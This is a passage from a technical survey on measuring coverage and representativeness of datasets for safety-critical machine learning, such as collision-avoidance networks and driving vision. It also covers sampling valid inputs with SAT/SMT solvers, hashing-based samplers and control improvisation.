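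In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied pairwise coverage to camera images for automated driving. Their example scene, a child crossing in front of a car, has ten parameters, including time of day, haze, street condition and the child's contrast with the background. The parameters have 11,520 combinations, of which 9,216 satisfy the rule that wet and icy streets always reflect light. The open-source tool PICT generated 21 tests that cover all 321 valid pairs of parameter values and 73 that cover all valid triples. Each test is only a description, so someone still has to render or record a matching image.

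Random choice was less efficient. Twenty-one random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, 50 missed about three, and 100 usually covered them all. Random sampling covers most pairs quickly, then mostly repeats combinations already in the data. Recordings from untargeted driving are likely to do worse, because rare conditions seldom occur together.

PICT can also start from existing tests and add only what is missing. Gladisch and colleagues had 420 tests that covered every pair in a model of roads and lanes with 15 parameters, then realized they had left out road friction, which all the tests assumed was normal. Adding very low, low and high friction quadrupled the number of combinations to 7.4 trillion but required only 63 new tests. When they instead gave each of the 420 tests a random friction value, nine out of ten trials needed no new tests and the other needed one. Developers who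 generate synthetic data can use this result by varying every setting the simulator allows, including those nobody has yet listed as relevant.

The same method can audit existing data. For Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, Gladisch and colleagues recorded which of 34 labeled classes appeared in each image. Each pair of classes has four combinations of present and absent, which makes 2,244 combinations in all. The training images covered 89.8 percent of them, and the validation images covered 82.9 percent. An engineer has to decide which gaps matter before generating data to fill them. The lack of any tunnel in the validation images matters, for example. Combinations without the camera car also counted as missing, because part of the car was visible in every training image, but those gaps don't matter.

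*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) makes the same point about a related coverage measure, which might suggest an image with sun, snow and a rainbow. Sahu and Carlan used this measure and others to enlarge test sets for recognizing stop signs and railway tracks, and performance fell on both tasks. The additions exposed weaknesses, but the result does not show how many were found by filling coverage gaps.

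More recently, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Kassel proposed combining written requirements with image generators to produce the missing data.

### Whether missing combinations predict errors

Researchers at Virginia Tech have tested whether coverage has any bearing on a model's accuracy. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for comparing two data sets, called set difference coverage. If S is the training data and T the data from a new setting, it gives the share of T's combinations that S lacks:

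> SDCC_t(T \ S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) report a comparison of aerial images of planes in northern and southern California. The southern images lacked 12 percent of the pairs in the northern ones, while the northern images lacked 2 percent of the pairs in the southern ones. A model trained on southern images performed worse in the north, but a model trained on northern images had no such drop in the south. These results are consistent with the measure, though a comparison of only two regions can't rule out other explanations.

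In a more controlled experiment, Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region in a map that a second network had learned. At a rotation of 45 degrees, images with at least one pair of factor values missing from the training data were harder to recognize. The first network recognized 18 percent of them and 49 percent of the rest.

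They were much less useful for predicting overall accuracy. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent, but the share of test pairs missing from the training data rose only from 7 to 9 percent. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test data, tracked the decline much better. Even that relationship disappeared in early experiments without the fourth factor, because rotation barely changes the loop or the darkness, and coverage could reflect the cause of the errors only when one of the factors captured it.

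A later method tests which factors affect a model's performance by withholding one combination from the training data, training a new model, and comparing its accuracy on test images with and without that combination. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reports that, for satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision (how many detections were correct) and recall (how many aircraft the model found). Season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. A developer could use such results to decide which parameters to divide into fine bins, but obtaining them requires training many models.

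Lanus and Freeman also report that retraining with a few images from the new setting, chosen because they contained missing combinations, improved accuracy more than adding the same number of randomly chosen images.

However, one example of a combination may be too few for training. One test is enough to reveal a fault in a conventional program, which usually fails every time it receives the faulty combination, but a learning algorithm adjusts its weights over repeated examples. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study with several simple learning algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. The evidence so far supports using coverage to identify combinations that may need new data, but does not establish how many examples to generate.

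### Describing gaps by patterns

A list of 74,000 empty cells is hard to read. If a data set for a landing system contains no fog, for example, the list will have a separate entry for every combination of fog with a runway, hour and wind speed. A shorter description uses patterns, in which each parameter has either a fixed value or the entry "any". A pattern is uncovered if fewer than k rows of the data match it, where k is the required number. An uncovered pattern is maximal if replacing any one of its fixed values with "any" makes it covered. The single pattern (fog, any, any, any) then replaces all the separate fog entries. Abolfazl Asudeh and co-authors introduced the search for maximal uncovered patterns in 2019.

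A simple search starts with a pattern that has "any" for every parameter and counts the matching rows. If a pattern matches enough rows, the program fixes one more parameter and counts again. If it matches too few, the program can ignore all more specific versions of that pattern, since they can't match more rows. The program then keeps the maximal patterns among the uncovered ones it reached.

This pruning helps in ordinary cases, but the search can take very long in the worst case. Thirty yes/no parameters have 3³⁰ patterns, or about 206 trillion, and even the maximal uncovered ones can be too numerous to list. For example, a data set might have 30 rows, each with "yes" for a different parameter and "no" for the rest, and coverage might require 16 matching rows. A pattern that fixes 15 parameters at "no" matches only 15 rows, while a pattern that fixes 14 matches 16. Every choice of 15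 parameters therefore gives a maximal uncovered pattern. There are more than 155 million such choices, and any algorithm that lists all the maximal uncovered patterns has to output each one. Restricting the search to patterns with at most two fixed values leaves 1,740 pairwise patterns to check, but it misses gaps that involve three or more conditions.

### Measures without bins

Bins impose arbitrary boundaries on continuous parameters, so two encounters one foot apart can fall in different cells while two that are 29 feet apart can share one. Several geometric measures avoid bins by using the distances between data points.

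The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the data, and its volume divided by the volume of the ODD gives a coverage figure. This figure detects gaps poorly. Four points at the corners of a square ODD give 100 percent coverage even though the middle is empty, and adding points inside the square cannot change the figure. A hull can also include forbidden conditions. For example, an ACAS Xu rule restricts the intruder's angle to two separate intervals, but the hull of points from both intervals contains the excluded angles between them. Using several smaller hulls gives a tighter boundary, as *Coverage Explorer* (2023) reports for simulated control systems.

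Another measure is the total volume covered by balls of fixed radius (hyperspheres in higher dimensions) centered on the data points. This does reflect gaps in the interior, but the result depends heavily on the radius. Balls near the edge extend beyond the ODD, so the figure can exceed 100 percent.

Hirschle and co-authors compared both measures in 2024, in Collins Aerospace's work on coverage-driven synthetic data. According to Stefani and colleagues, they found that the hull also becomes hard to compute in many dimensions, and they proposed kernel density estimation as a more scalable alternative. This method places a smooth bump K of width w on each of the n data points and averages them:

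> density(x) = (1/n) × Σ K_w(x − xᵢ)

Regions where the density is low are candidates for new synthetic data. Developers can use the density to choose where to generate data, which they cannot do with a single percentage. But the width of the bumps raises the same problem as bin size, since wide bumps smooth over real gaps and narrow ones leave gaps between almost all points. The developer also has to choose the density below which a region counts as a gap.

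In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) define a condition as covered if at least k data points lie within a chosen distance of it. In two dimensions, they compute the uncovered region exactly by dividing the plane according to which data points are nearest. In higher dimensions, they use a randomized approximation.

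Kernels can also define the ODD itself. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) centers a kernel with a peak height of 1 on each recorded condition and combines the kernels into a score between 0 and 1. Conditions that score above a threshold belong to the ODD. This is useful when experts can't write down how the parameters depend on each other. However, a dangerous condition far from all recorded data falls outside the ODD, so the method can't reveal it as a gap.

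### Bin size, missing parameters and wrong outputs

A developer can change a coverage figure by resizing the bins, without changing the data. With one bin per parameter, a single data point gives 100 percent coverage. If Stefani and colleagues had halved the width of all three sets of bins before applying their constraints, the 192,000 cells would have become 1,536,000, and coverage would have been between 0.42 and 3.36 percent. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a rough rule that bins are too coarse if very many data points share one, and too fine if developers could not realistically fill them. Stefani and colleagues recommend finer bins for parameters with more influence on safety, although their own study used equal bins.

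Coverage depends as much on the list of possible values as on the bins. Lanus and Freeman give an example with four animals, described by whether they have hair, whether they bear live young and whether they live in the ocean or the woods. These animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, or 83 percent. The documentation for *CODEX*, the Virginia Tech National Security Institute's software for measuring coverage, uses the same four animals but adds desert and arctic as possible habitats, which lowers coverage to 10 of 20 pairs, or 50 percent. A developer should therefore fix the parameters, values and bins before seeing the result and report them alongside it.

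Parameters that nobody listed, such as dirt on a camera lens, do not affect the coverage figure. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions that a system may encounter, and coverage concerns only the ODD. Dola and co-authors developed a partial remedy that applies combinatorial testing to the internal variables of a generative model instead of to parameters chosen by an engineer. This can vary features that nobody listed, but the model learns its variables from existing data, which may not include images taken through a dirty lens.

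Coverage also doesn't measure whether the model's outputs are correct. In the experiment with rotated digits, the network recognized only 21 percent of the fully covered images at 90 degrees. A single correct output is also weak evidence about the rest of its cell. If a model fails in 10 percent of a cell, one random test there has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, and it takes 29 tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Testing all 76,416 VerticalCAS cells this way would take about 2.2 million tests. If the failures occupy only 1 percent of a cell, each cell needs 299 tests.

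## How data are compared with the conditions of use

A data set can fill every cell of an ODD and still misrepresent operation, because coverage does not measure what share of the data falls in each cell. To check whether the data are representative, a developer divides a parameter into k bins and compares two distributions. The target P gives the share of operation, pᵢ, that the developer expects in bin i, and Q gives the share of the data, qᵢ, in that bin. The data are representative at this resolution if Q is close enough to P, so the developer has to choose a target, a measure of distance and a tolerance.

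### Where the target comes from

In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026), Stefani and colleagues rank the sources that can support a parameter's target. The developer uses records of real operation if they are available, and otherwise turns to a reference simulation, then to a physical or statistical argument for a particular shape, and finally to expert judgment or an existing standard. If none of these supports a target, the developer marks the parameter as undefined and investigates further. The developer documents the source and the reasoning so that an authority can trace them.

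Even good records leave the frequency of rare conditions uncertain. If an event occurs on average ten times in a million hours, one set of million-hour records could easily contain six occurrences and another fourteen. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a probabilistic method that compares the features of a set of driving scenarios with those of the target operational domain, while treating the domain's true distribution as unknown.

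### Why the usual test depends on sample size

Statisticians commonly compare data with a target using the chi-squared statistic. If Oᵢ is the number of data points in bin i and n is the total, the target predicts n·pᵢ points in that bin, and

> χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

The test rejects the data when χ² exceeds a threshold, set so that independent draws from the target would be rejected only 5 percent of the time. The threshold is 3.84 for two bins and rises with the number of bins. It is reliable only if the target predicts at least about five points in every bin.

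The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the distance between the two distributions without reference to n:

> D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The measure is zero when the distributions are identical. It grows without limit as the share of data in a bin that matters in operation approaches zero, and is infinite if such a bin is empty.

Replacing Oᵢ with n·qᵢ turns the first formula into χ² = n · Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ. The sum depends only on the proportions, so if they stay fixed, χ² is proportional to the size of the data set, n. The following figures are for a target of 50/50.

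| Data | Samples | χ² | Verdict at 5% | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 50 | 2.0 | Accepted | 0.0204 |
| 51/49 | 1,000 | 0.4 | Accepted | 0.0002 |
| 51/49 | 1,970,000 | 788 | Rejected | 0.0002 |

The test accepts the worst match in the table and rejects one that is a hundred times closer by divergence. A 51/49 split fails once there are more than about 9,600 samples. The rejection is statistically correct, since 1.97 million samples are enough to establish that the split isn't exactly even. But the test doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter, which is what a developer needs to know.

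### The ForMuLA study of bearing life

A shortage of data hindered an early attempt to apply such tests in aviation. EASA and Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA) in April 2023. They studied a deep neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, according to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

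The ODD prescribed a normal distribution for the time spent in each flight regime (type of flying). The ForMuLA team compared the durations in the data with these distributions, mainly using the chi-squared test. They also tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Lilliefors and Anderson-Darling tests, which don't require binned data because they compare cumulative distributions.

Stefani and colleagues reported that a test could reject data that looked like a good match on a plot. Changing the 5 percent significance level could change the result, but the new level would need its own justification. The data set was also small, and some bins had expected counts too low for the chi-squared test to be reliable. The study showed that developers can test an aviation data set against a written distribution, but it tested only one simple feature and produced only a pass or a fail.

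Despite the project's name, these data checks were not formal methods. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a Collins Aerospace presentation, lists them as statistical and lists formal verification only for the network's behavior. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes that verification. One requirement was stability, meaning that a small change in the input should change the estimate only slightly. Another was monotonicity. For example, if a bearing's measured condition steadily worsens, its predicted life should never increase.

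Both requirements ought to hold for all inputs. To make the problem manageable for existing tools, Kirov and colleagues checked them only in regions around points in the test set. They combined abstract interpretation with falsification. Abstract interpretation computes outer bounds on the network's output over a whole region, and proves the requirement if the bounds satisfy it. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the requirement holds, falsification can still search for an input that violates it.

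This approach makes the proofs depend on the data. A proof about the neighborhood of a test point does not cover parts of the ODD that have no test points, so any gap in the test set is also a gap in the verification. Kirov and colleagues left for future work the question of how well the local checks approximate the global requirements.

The bearing network has since become a standard test problem for verifiers. Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the trained models, test data and example properties in *Benchmark*. The problem, which has three networks of different sizes, appears in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). In the stability properties, between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 percent, and in the monotonicity properties, inputs shift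 by 5 to 20 percent. A third type of property requires the predicted life to stay in a given range whenever the inputs are in given ranges. EASA concluded from ForMuLA that formal tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

### Two collision-avoidance data sets

In the August 2026 study, Stefani and colleagues encountered the opposite problem. They examined 1.97 million rows of simulation data for VerticalCAS and its counterpart HorizontalCAS, which advises aircraft on turning. Each simulated encounter began about 55 seconds before closest approach, and the aircraft started following the network's advice at about 30 seconds.

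All the targets came from expert judgment and engineering assumptions. Relative altitude and the aircraft's own vertical rate were assumed to follow normal distributions because extreme vertical rates, for instance, are rare in ordinary flight. The other targets were uniform distributions.

The chi-squared test rejected every parameter. That included VerticalCAS's time to closest approach, which follows its target almost exactly, and changing the number of bins didn't help. Stefani and colleagues therefore used the divergence together with Cramér's V, which removes the sample size from chi-squared:

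> V = √(χ² / n)

In the 51/49 example, V is 0.02 at both sample sizes. For the divergence, the share of any empty bin was set to one in a million to keep the result finite.

EASA sets no limits for either measure, so Stefani and colleagues proposed their own as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. They rate a divergence below 0.05 as "excellent", below 0.15 as "good", and 0.5 or more as "fail". The corresponding limits for V are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A parameter counts as representative if every bin contains data and both measures are within tolerance, for instance "good" or better.

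| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | D | V as reported | V × √(k − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VerticalCAS** | | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 | 1.67 |
| Own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 | 2.35 |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.01 |
| **HorizontalCAS** | | | | | |
| Distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 | 0.21 |
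| Bearing of intruder | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 | 2.77 |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 | 5.54 |
| Intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 | 0.09 |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 | 0.06 |

Four parameters met the criterion. The other four had empty bins and failed on divergence, yet their V values were "good" for altitude and "moderate" for vertical rate and bearing. Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the divergence's sensitivity to empty bins.

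This explanation doesn't work for the bearing, where less than 1 percent of the bins were empty. With 100 bins and a uniform target, one empty bin adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001), or about 0.09, to a total of 1.12.

The reported values of V are probably too small. If V were 0.0013 for VerticalCAS's time to closest approach, χ² would be at most 1.97 million × 0.0013², or about 3.3. That is far below the threshold of about 123 for 100 bins, so the test would have accepted the data, but it rejected them. The paper's discussion describes V as normalized by both the sample size and the degrees of freedom (k − 1), but the formula divides only by the sample size. The extra division would make V about ten times smaller with 100 bins. The last column of the table reverses this division, and the corrected values fit the divergence for most parameters, although the value for intruder speed still looks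 too low. With these corrected values, all four parameters with empty bins clearly fail on both measures, and distance drops from "excellent" to "moderate".

### What a good or bad score can mean

A dataset may score poorly because the target distribution is unrealistic. Most of the simulated intruders were within 500 feet of the aircraft's altitude, while the assumed normal distribution spread them over 2,800 feet in either direction. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences. They recommend replacing the assumed targets with distributions from air traffic surveillance, against which the same data might pass.

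A passing score can also be uninformative. Time to closest approach is uniformly distributed because the simulator recorded each encounter at regular intervals leading up to that point. Almost any set of encounters recorded this way would pass, including one in which every intruder came from the same direction.

Rare conditions barely affect either measure. Suppose a data set matches operation exactly except that it omits a condition that makes up 0.1 percent of operation. Its divergence is about 0.006 and its V about 0.03, so it counts as "excellent" on both measures. Requiring every bin to contain data would reveal the omission if the condition had its own bin, but not if it were a combination of values that each occur elsewhere in the data.

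A wider problem is that the study compares one parameter at a time, so it can miss wrong combinations. Suppose fog and low sun each occur in half of all landings, independently of each other. If each also occurs in half of the data, but always with the other, both parameters match their targets. Yet the data contain no landings with only one of the two conditions, although these make up half of actual landings. Developers could compare whole cells instead, but they would then need a target for each cell and far more data. Even with a uniform target, an average of five points in each of the 76,416 VerticalCAS cells would require about 382,000 independent samples. Successive rows from one encounter are not independent, so 1.97 million rows may not be enough.

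### Correcting a deliberately skewed test set

Filling gaps makes a data set more complete but usually less representative. Suppose a condition makes up 0.1 percent of operation, and a developer generates enough examples to bring it to 20 percent of the test set. The divergence from operation is then about 0.22, which is "moderate" on the scale above. V is about 6.3, far beyond the limit for "fail". It is this high because V divides by the target share, so an excess of a rare condition raises it sharply.

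The developer doesn't have to discard the extra examples. Each one can instead receive a weight equal to its condition's share in operation divided by its share in the test set:

> w = p / q

The q in the weight cancels the q in the test set, so the average weighted error is p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …, which is the error in use, as in the earlier example of ten weather conditions. Suppose the test set has 10,000 examples, and the model fails on 10 percent of those in the rare condition and 1 percent of the rest.

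| | Examples | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare condition | 2,000 | 200 | 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 80 | 0.999 / 0.8 ≈ 1.249 | 99.9 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 280 (2.8%) | | 100.9 (1.009%) |

The developer should report the reweighted figure, 1.009 percent, as the expected failure rate in service. The raw figure, 2.8 percent, depends on how many rare examples the developer generated, so it does not estimate performance in operation and is useful only for comparing versions of a model on the same test set. To support a claim that the system is safe in the rare condition, the developer should report the failure rate in that condition, 10 percent, because it has almost no effect on the reweighted average.

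The extra examples make that 10 percent estimate much more reliable. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten examples of the rare condition, and the model would have a 35 percent chance of handling all ten correctly. With 2,000 examples of the condition, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. The developer then has 8,000 ordinary examples instead of about 9,990, which reduces precision only slightly.

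Reweighting works badly when a condition is under-represented in the test set. If a condition made up 20 percent of operation but only 0.1 percent of the test set, each of its ten examples would have a weight of 200, and a single failure would add two percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², summed over all examples. It is about 250 here, compared with about 8,000 for the test set in the table. If a condition has no examples at all, q is zero and the weight is undefined. A developer therefore has to add examples of any missing conditions before reweighting can correct the proportions.

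Any error in the target carries over to the weights. If the rare condition actually made up 1 percent of operation, the expected failure rate would rise only from 1.009 to 1.09 percent, but failures in that condition would become ten times as frequent, rising from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A developer who is unsure of p can report the result for a range of values.

Weights also correct only the proportions between conditions, not a biased choice of examples within a condition. If the developer had found the 2,000 rare examples by searching for inputs on which the model fails, the calculated failure rate for that condition would be 100 percent, whatever the true rate was. Such counterexamples can prove that a weakness exists, but estimating how often the model fails requires examples drawn without regard to its output.

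## How valid inputs are sampled from logical constraints

Once a developer knows which conditions a data set lacks, the next step is to produce inputs that meet those conditions and obey every other rule of the domain. When an input is a list of numbers and categories, such as a patient record or an aircraft encounter, the developer can write the rules as a logical formula and use a solver to find inputs that satisfy it. (For images, developers usually write rules about the scene and then render it.)

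### How a solver finds a valid input

A SAT solver searches for values that satisfy a formula over true/false variables. Suppose the formula has three variables and one rule, "a implies b and c". The solver represents this rule as two clauses that must both hold, "not a, or b" and "not a, or c". It assigns a trial value to one variable and derives what follows. If it sets a to true, the clauses force b and c to be true, which completes a valid assignment. When a trial value leads to a contradiction, the solver undoes it and adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible. It stops when every variable has a value or when it has proved that no valid assignment exists.

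An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles arithmetic as well as yes/no logic. It treats each inequality as a yes/no variable, chooses which inequalities should hold, and checks whether any numbers satisfy them all. For the ACAS Xu rule about intruders that are not ahead, it might choose θ ≥ 0.7 and return θ = 0.7. If it chose both θ ≥ 0.7 and θ ≤ −0.7, the arithmetic check would fail and it would try another combination.

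### Why repeated calls give a biased sample

Solvers are built to find one valid assignment quickly, and nothing in the procedure makes all valid assignments equally likely. With the same settings, a solver returns the same assignment every time. A developer can add a clause that forbids each earlier assignment, but this is slow when there are millions to forbid. Another approach is to derive many assignments from a single one. *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity* (2025) reports that the resulting assignments closely resemble each other, and that calling an optimizing solver often enough to vary the starting point takes a lot of computation.

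Developers can also randomize the solver's guesses. Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020) did this in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* when training a neural network to write small programs from input-output examples. They generated ten examples for each of 29.4 million programs, partly at random and partly with the solver Z3, which they used to cover as many branches of each program as possible. To spread the inputs out, they had Z3 randomly choose the first value to try for each variable.

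A solver that guesses values at random still doesn't sample uniformly. The rule "a implies b and c" has five valid assignments: four where a is false, since b and c can then take any value, and one where all three are true. If the solver flips a fair coin for a, and then for b and c when they are free, it picks the all-true assignment with probability one half and each of the others with probability one eighth. Under uniform sampling, each would have probability one fifth.

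A uniform sample isn't always what a developer needs. Suppose the variable a means "the engine has failed" and a failure fixes the values of ten other yes/no variables, which can otherwise take any values. There are then 1,025 valid assignments, and only one includes a failure. Uniform sampling would produce a failure about 0.1 percent of the time, while a solver that first sets a by coin flip would produce one half the time. The coin flip is better for testing engine failures, but the developer should choose that distribution deliberately rather than inherit it from the solver's search order.

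### Rejection, hashing and counting

The simplest way to get a uniform sample is rejection sampling. The developer draws all variables at random, keeps the result if it satisfies the rules, and otherwise draws again. If a share p of all draws is valid, each valid sample takes 1/p draws on average. In the three-variable example, five of the eight possible assignments are valid, so the average is 1.6 draws. With 30 independent rules that each hold half the time, the average is more than a billion.

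Only about one in 40 million random inputs drawn from the ACAS Xu networks' full input ranges satisfies the conditions of the head-on specification. But those conditions limit each input separately, so a developer can draw each value from its permitted interval instead of sampling the full ranges and rejecting invalid inputs. Rejection becomes a problem when the rules link several variables.

Developers can reject inputs for reasons other than invalidity. *Coverage Explorer* makes sampled states less likely to resemble earlier ones by using a score that rises less when a new state is close to an old one. In its example, two distant states score 2.0, and adding a third state close to one of them raises the score to only 2.595.

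Hashing makes near-uniform sampling possible when valid assignments are too rare for rejection and too numerous to list. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), Kuldeep Meel's doctoral thesis, describes the core idea as dividing the valid assignments at random into small cells of roughly equal size and then picking one assignment from a random cell. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write several random parity rules. Each one selects about half of the variables at random and requires that an even number of them be true, or an odd number, depending on a coin flip.
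2. Add these rules to the formula. Each rule removes about half of the valid assignments, so 14 rules reduce a million to about 61.
3. Have a SAT solver list all the assignments that remain.
4. If their number is within preset limits, pick one at random. Otherwise, return nothing and start again.

Every valid assignment has the same chance of satisfying the parity rules. The sampler then picks at random from the assignments that satisfy them. Because the number of these is similar each time, every valid assignment has nearly the same overall chance of being picked. If there are N valid assignments and the developer accepts a tolerance τ, an almost-uniform sampler returns each one with a probability between 1/((1 + τ)N) and (1 + τ)/N.

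The amount of computation depends on how many assignments a cell may hold. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* (2013) calculates that one theoretical limit, 2n² for n variables, would require finding about two million assignments for a formula with 1,000 variables. The paper introduced UniWit, which has a weaker guarantee but can handle much larger formulas. Its successor UniGen, from *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014), writes parity rules only over variables that determine all the others. For example, if the speeds and headings of two aircraft determine their closing speed, the parity rules can leave out the bits that encode it. Meel's thesis reports that UniGen scales to hundreds of thousands of variables.

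Counting the solutions makes exactly uniform sampling possible. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) describes Smarch, a tool that counts the solutions, picks a random number up to that count, and uses it to set one variable at a time. In the three-variable example, Smarch would set a to false for four of the five possible numbers and to true for the other. This removes the bias of the coin flip, but counting all solutions is usually much harder than finding one.

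All these methods sample yes/no variables, so a developer has to encode numbers as bits. The meaning of "uniform" then depends on the encoding. For example, a sample that is uniform in distance is not uniform in time to closest approach when speeds vary.

For testing, coverage may matter more than uniformity. *Towards Comprehensive Sampling of SMT Solutions* (2025) presents PanSampler, which chooses solutions that exercise different parts of the formula. On real software, it needed 32.6 to 76.4 percent fewer test cases to detect the same faults. This result is for conventional programs and doesn't show that the same inputs would be good training data.

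### Control improvisation

Control improvisation, which Seshia and colleagues proposed for data generation, lets the developer specify how strongly to favor some valid inputs over others. *Control Improvisation* (2014) introduced the problem with two examples, improvising a melody and fuzz testing (feeding random inputs to a program to expose bugs). In both cases the outputs must vary while following firm rules. *Control Improvisation* (2017) gives three conditions. Let I be the set of outputs that satisfy the hard constraint, A the set of outputs in I that also satisfy the soft constraint, and D(w) the probability of generating output w.

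> Hard constraint: P(output is in I) = 1
>
> Soft constraint: P(output is in A) ≥ 1 − ε
>
> Randomness: λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I

Every output must satisfy the hard constraint, but an individual output may break the soft constraint, which applies to the distribution. The upper bound ρ on each output's probability keeps the generator from producing a few outputs too often, and a lower bound λ above zero ensures that every valid output can appear. Uniform sampling is the special case in which there is no soft constraint and λ and ρ both equal 1/N, where N is the number of valid outputs.

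Suppose the hard constraint is "a implies b and c", and the developer wants a to be true at least half the time, so ε = 1/2. Only one valid assignment makes a true, so its probability must be at least 1/2, and ρ can't be lower than that. The other four share the remaining probability, so λ can't exceed 1/8. The coin flip's distribution meets these conditions exactly, but now it is a written requirement. If the developer also set ρ to 1/5, no generator could meet both requirements.

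Counting the outputs is enough to detect such conflicts before generating anything. Write |I| for the number of outputs in I, and |A| for the number in A. When λ is above zero, a solution exists if and only if:

> 1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ, |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ and |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

*Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) extends the method to generators that take turns with an adversary, and requires all three conditions to hold whatever the adversary does. This suits tests in which the surroundings react, such as one where a simulated car must behave unpredictably but legally among other drivers.

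### Sampling each region of behavior

Region decomposition divides a program's inputs into regions according to what the program does with them. The company Imandra sells a reasoning engine that does this automatically. Imandra describes each region by constraints on the inputs, a result that holds throughout the region, and sample points that satisfy the constraints. The smallest example in Imandra's *Region Decomposition* is a function that returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for all others, so it has two regions, x > 0 and x ≤ 0.

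The result can also be a formula. For example, the VerticalCAS altitude limit rises with the time left to closest approach in the region below 26.25 seconds, and is constant in the region from 26.25 seconds up. With one-second bins, this boundary falls inside a bin, but region decomposition finds it exactly, so a developer can place samples on both sides of it.

Imandra's *Trustworthy AI* claims that sampling from regions lets a learning algorithm encounter every edge case with less data, but gives no figures. Imandra's *First Steps* shows how to generate training data for a network that learns to add numbers written as up to seven characters. Rules limit digits to 0–9 and control the order of the characters. *First Steps* doesn't report the trained network's accuracy.

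The company has measured a different benefit. Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Imandra CodeLogician*, asked language models about the possible behaviors, decision boundaries and edge cases of programs. Models that could use the reasoning engine scored 41 to 47 percentage points higher than models working alone. The correct answers came from formal modeling and automated decomposition, which favors a tool that uses the same methods. The experiment did not train a model on the sampled inputs, so no published numbers support the claim about training data.

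Region decomposition requires access to the program being decomposed, but a trained model may be available only as a black box. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) fits a decision tree to imitate the model and spreads test inputs equally over the tree's branches. If the tree imitates the model poorly, its branches will not reflect how the model behaves. Sampling equally from each branch or region also over-represents the small ones, so the test results need to be reweighted to estimate the error rate in use.

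### Forcing a generative model to obey rules

A solver can return any combination of a patient's age, weight and blood pressure that the rules permit, even a very unusual one. Constraint layers in a generative model are meant to make every row satisfy the rules while keeping the realistic combinations the model learns from records.

The layer in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* handles linear inequalities joined by "and". It takes the features of a generated row in a fixed order and clamps each one to the range that the rules allow, given the features already set:

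> corrected xᵢ = min(max(xᵢ, lower bound), upper bound)

To ensure that later features still have valid values, the layer first combines each lower bound on a feature with each upper bound on that feature, which gives extra rules for the earlier features. For example, the rules x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5 place x₂ between 5 and x₁, which is possible only if x₁ > 5. The layer therefore corrects x₁ before x₂. If the smallest step above 5 is 0.1, it changes the row (7, 3) to (7, 5.1) and the row (3, 3) to (5.1, 5.1).

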